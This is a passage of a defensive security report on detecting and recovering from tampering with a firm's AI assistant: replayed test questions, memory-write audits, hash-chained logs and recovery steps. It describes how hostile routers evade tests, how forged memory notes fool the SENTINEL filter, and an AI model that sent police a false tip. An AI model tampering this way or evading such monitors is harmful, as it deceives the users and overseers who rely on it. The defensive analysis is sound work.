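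### Replaying fixed test questions

Comparing hashes doesn't work for memories and documents, because they change all day. The firm can instead keep a list of questions with known answers and run the questions through the whole live system. The check works only if a wrong fact, such as a new address for Harlow, shows up in at least one answer.

Suppose the firm replays 200 random past requests a day as test questions. If the tampering affects 1% of requests, the chance that at least one test question is affected is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. The emails to Harlow are only 20 of 50,000 daily requests, so the chance of catching tampering that affects only them is 8%. Raising it to 95% would take about 7,500 questions a day. It's much cheaper to write one question for each supplier address and bank account that the assistant uses.

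The test also has to allow for ordinary variation in the model's answers. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, notes that a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice for the same input. The program should therefore compare facts rather than wording. Even then, if 1% of answers are wrong by chance, asking 200 questions a day would produce about two false alarms. Raising an alarm only when a question fails twice in a row would cut that to about one every 50 days, if the mistakes are independent.

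A clean test result is only weak evidence that the gateway is safe. Crosley describes two routers from the study by Liu, Shou and colleagues. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only coding agents running without approvals on projects written in Rust or Go. A daily test of 200 questions might get past the first router's 50-request delay, but it wouldn't trigger the second. An intruder who recognizes the test account can also leave its traffic alone.

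### Matching memory writes to conversations

At the firm, a memory should appear only after its owner has talked to the assistant, so a program can look for memories with no matching conversation, changes to old records, and writes by an unexpected account. It has to detect even a single stray record, because counting writes catches only large attacks. Adding 40,000 forged memories in an afternoon would stand out, but the FARMA attack on agents' notes takes only 23 writes (three forged notes in one store, then ten in each of two).

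The account name should come from the database's own access log, because an intruder can forge the label on a record. In tests by Karamchandani and colleagues, the label check in the SENTINEL filter gave FARMA's notes the lowest possible suspicion score because their labels were forged. Removing the part of the filter that examines the text for signs of forgery raised the attack's success rate from 0% back to 100%, while removing any of the other four parts did not change it.

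This check misses false memories that the assistant saves itself after reading a forged page, because those have a real conversation behind them.

### A log that the gateway can't alter

The application should also record the exact context it sends for each request, the response and every tool call it runs, and link them with an identifier. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, tells organizations to establish ongoing visibility into their agents. According to TechInformed, the guidance covers prompts, tool calls, memory use, decisions, and changes to identities and permissions.

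Liu, Shou and colleagues tested an append-only *transparency log* as a defense against hostile routers. Each entry holds the request, the response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the raw response. After an incident, investigators can use the log to work out which sessions passed through the router and what those sessions exposed, but the log doesn't block attacks.

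A simple way to make such a log resist editing is to link its entries:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Changing entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. An intruder who controls the log server could recompute them all, so the firm should copy the newest fingerprint to a separate system every few minutes. Comparing the log's fingerprints with the copies would then reveal changes to anything logged before the last copy.

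None of this ensures that an entry is true, because the application records whatever the gateway passes on. To find an altered recipient, the firm also needs the provider's copy of the answer, fetched without using the gateway, and the tool's own log of what it did. Not every provider will supply its copy. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company argues that firms should trust the log of the system that received an action (here, the tool) over the agent's own account.

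| What the three records show | Where the tampering probably happened |
|---|---|
| The provider's copy differs from the application's | Gateway |
| The application's copy differs from the tool's | Orchestrator or tool |
| All three contain the same false address | Prompt, memory or document index; the logged context shows which |

Storage costs are modest. Log entries in the test by Liu, Shou and colleagues took about 1.26 KB each. At that size, 50,000 requests a day would produce 63 MB a day, or 23 GB a year. Their test traffic was synthetic, though, and real contexts could be a hundred times longer. The firm can save space by storing each version of the system prompt once and logging only its hash.

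Privacy is harder, because the log holds everyone's conversations and would be worth stealing. Crosley advises removing secrets from requests before logging them. Deleting entries early also reduces the exposure, but the firm may need them for months. An attacker used LiteLLM's leaked master key about four and a half months after it leaked. TechRadar's article cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police, which went undetected for 72 days. In either case, a firm that kept logs for only 30 days would have already deleted the entries from the start of the incident.

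### What each check contributes

The next table applies the checks to the earlier 14-day breaches, supposing that the firm now finds each one after a day.

| Tampering | What a check has to detect on the first day | Reached in 1 day | Reached in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | A prompt hash that matches no approved version | 10,000 users | 39,300 users |
| Forged page that 1% of requests retrieve | A wrong fact in a test answer | 490 users | 6,300 users |
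| Forged memory for one team | A memory with no matching conversation | 50 users | 196 users |
| Redirected emails to Harlow | A recipient that differs between the provider's copy and the application's | 20 emails | 280 emails |

The prompt comparison is the easiest to rely on. The gateway check is the hardest, because it needs the provider's help and a program that compares the records every day. A log that nobody reads until a supplier complains won't shorten the dwell time.

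### Recovering

Official guidance for this kind of breach is incomplete. In NIST's outline, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) count compromised infrastructure as a form of attack on AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide to cover AI.

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten practices for AI agents that break their operator's rules on their own. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices class an action caused by an adversary's instructions as "instructed" and exclude it from their main definition. The definition therefore also excludes most of what an intruder could do through the firm's prompt store.

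The firm also has to decide before any breach what to do with the assistant during an investigation. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns in its guidebook that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so every system needs a plan for that period. One reasonable plan is to keep the assistant running without memory, document search, email or payments.

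The Coalition for Secure AI advises copying evidence before containing an incident, since steps such as resetting memory destroy it. After taking those copies, the firm could proceed as follows:

1. **Stop writes.** Make the prompt store, memory store and document index read-only, and turn off the background job that saves memories. Otherwise the assistant may keep making new copies of the false address.
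2. **Cut off the breached service.** Disconnect it and the tools that act outside the firm. Isolating one machine may not be enough, because the intruder may have keys to others.
3. **Replace keys.** Rebuild the breached server first, since leftover code like the RAGFlow intruder's would pass on any fresh keys. Then use the write-access inventory to replace every key the server could read, all at once, and confirm that the old ones no longer work. Both LiteLLM attacks trace back to credentials that should already have stopped working.
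4. **Restore prompts and settings** from the approved copies. A backup of the live database may contain the intruder's edit.
5. **Find records written or derived since the breach began**, including any conversations that the firm has since used to train a model.
6. **Review actions taken.** Check every email, payment and file change in the tools' own logs against a source the intruder couldn't edit, such as signed contracts. Someone should start on payments at once, without waiting for the earlier steps, because a bank may still be able to stop a recent one.
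7. **Tell affected users** which answers and actions to recheck. Harlow also needs to know, and the law may set a short deadline for reporting the breach.

Before turning everything back on, the firm should replay its test questions. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices also call for checking that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting agents. An intruder may have switched some of them off.

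Public accounts of real recoveries cover only part of this list. LiteLLM published a clean release six days after the March attack and told affected users to treat every credential on their systems as stolen. But it was restoring software, for which it had a trusted original. The public accounts of the incidents covered here don't describe anyone cleaning a poisoned memory store.

### Deleting everything or sorting the records

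The document index is fairly easy to repair because the firm can rebuild it from the original files. Memories often have no original, so the firm must either delete everything saved since the breach began or separate the good records from the bad.

Suppose the assistant saves one memory a day for each active user, for a total of 140,000 in 14 days. If a forged page misdirected Harlow emails throughout that time, and the assistant saved the false address in half of the 280 affected conversations, 140 of the memories are bad. Deleting all 140,000 would remove 999 good memories for each bad one.

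With provenance records, the firm can look up which conversations used the forged page, delete the memories that came from them, and do the same for anything derived from those memories. That would remove the 140 and little else, as long as the intruder couldn't edit the records.

Without provenance, the firm has to judge each memory by its text. Suppose it uses a model that recognizes 95% of the bad memories and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would delete 133 bad memories and about 1,400 good ones, and leave seven false addresses in use. Searching for the exact false address would do better here because the firm already knows it, but that search wouldn't find anything else the intruder may have planted.

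The firm could instead hide all 140,000 memories and check only those that determine where money, messages or files go. If those make up 2%, checking all 2,800 at a minute each would take about 47 hours. The rest could stay hidden until users confirm them.

Deleting everything also requires knowing when the breach began, and each extra day of uncertainty adds another 10,000 memories to the number deleted. If the former contractor left 180 days ago and no log shows when someone first used the old password, a cautious firm would have to delete 1.8 million memories. If the firm knows the breach lasted only one day, it would lose just 10,000, about one for each person who used the assistant that day. Deletion is then the better choice, because it leaves no false memory behind and users can easily replace what they lost. If the intruder overwrote older memories, the firm would still need a backup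 from before the breach to recover them.
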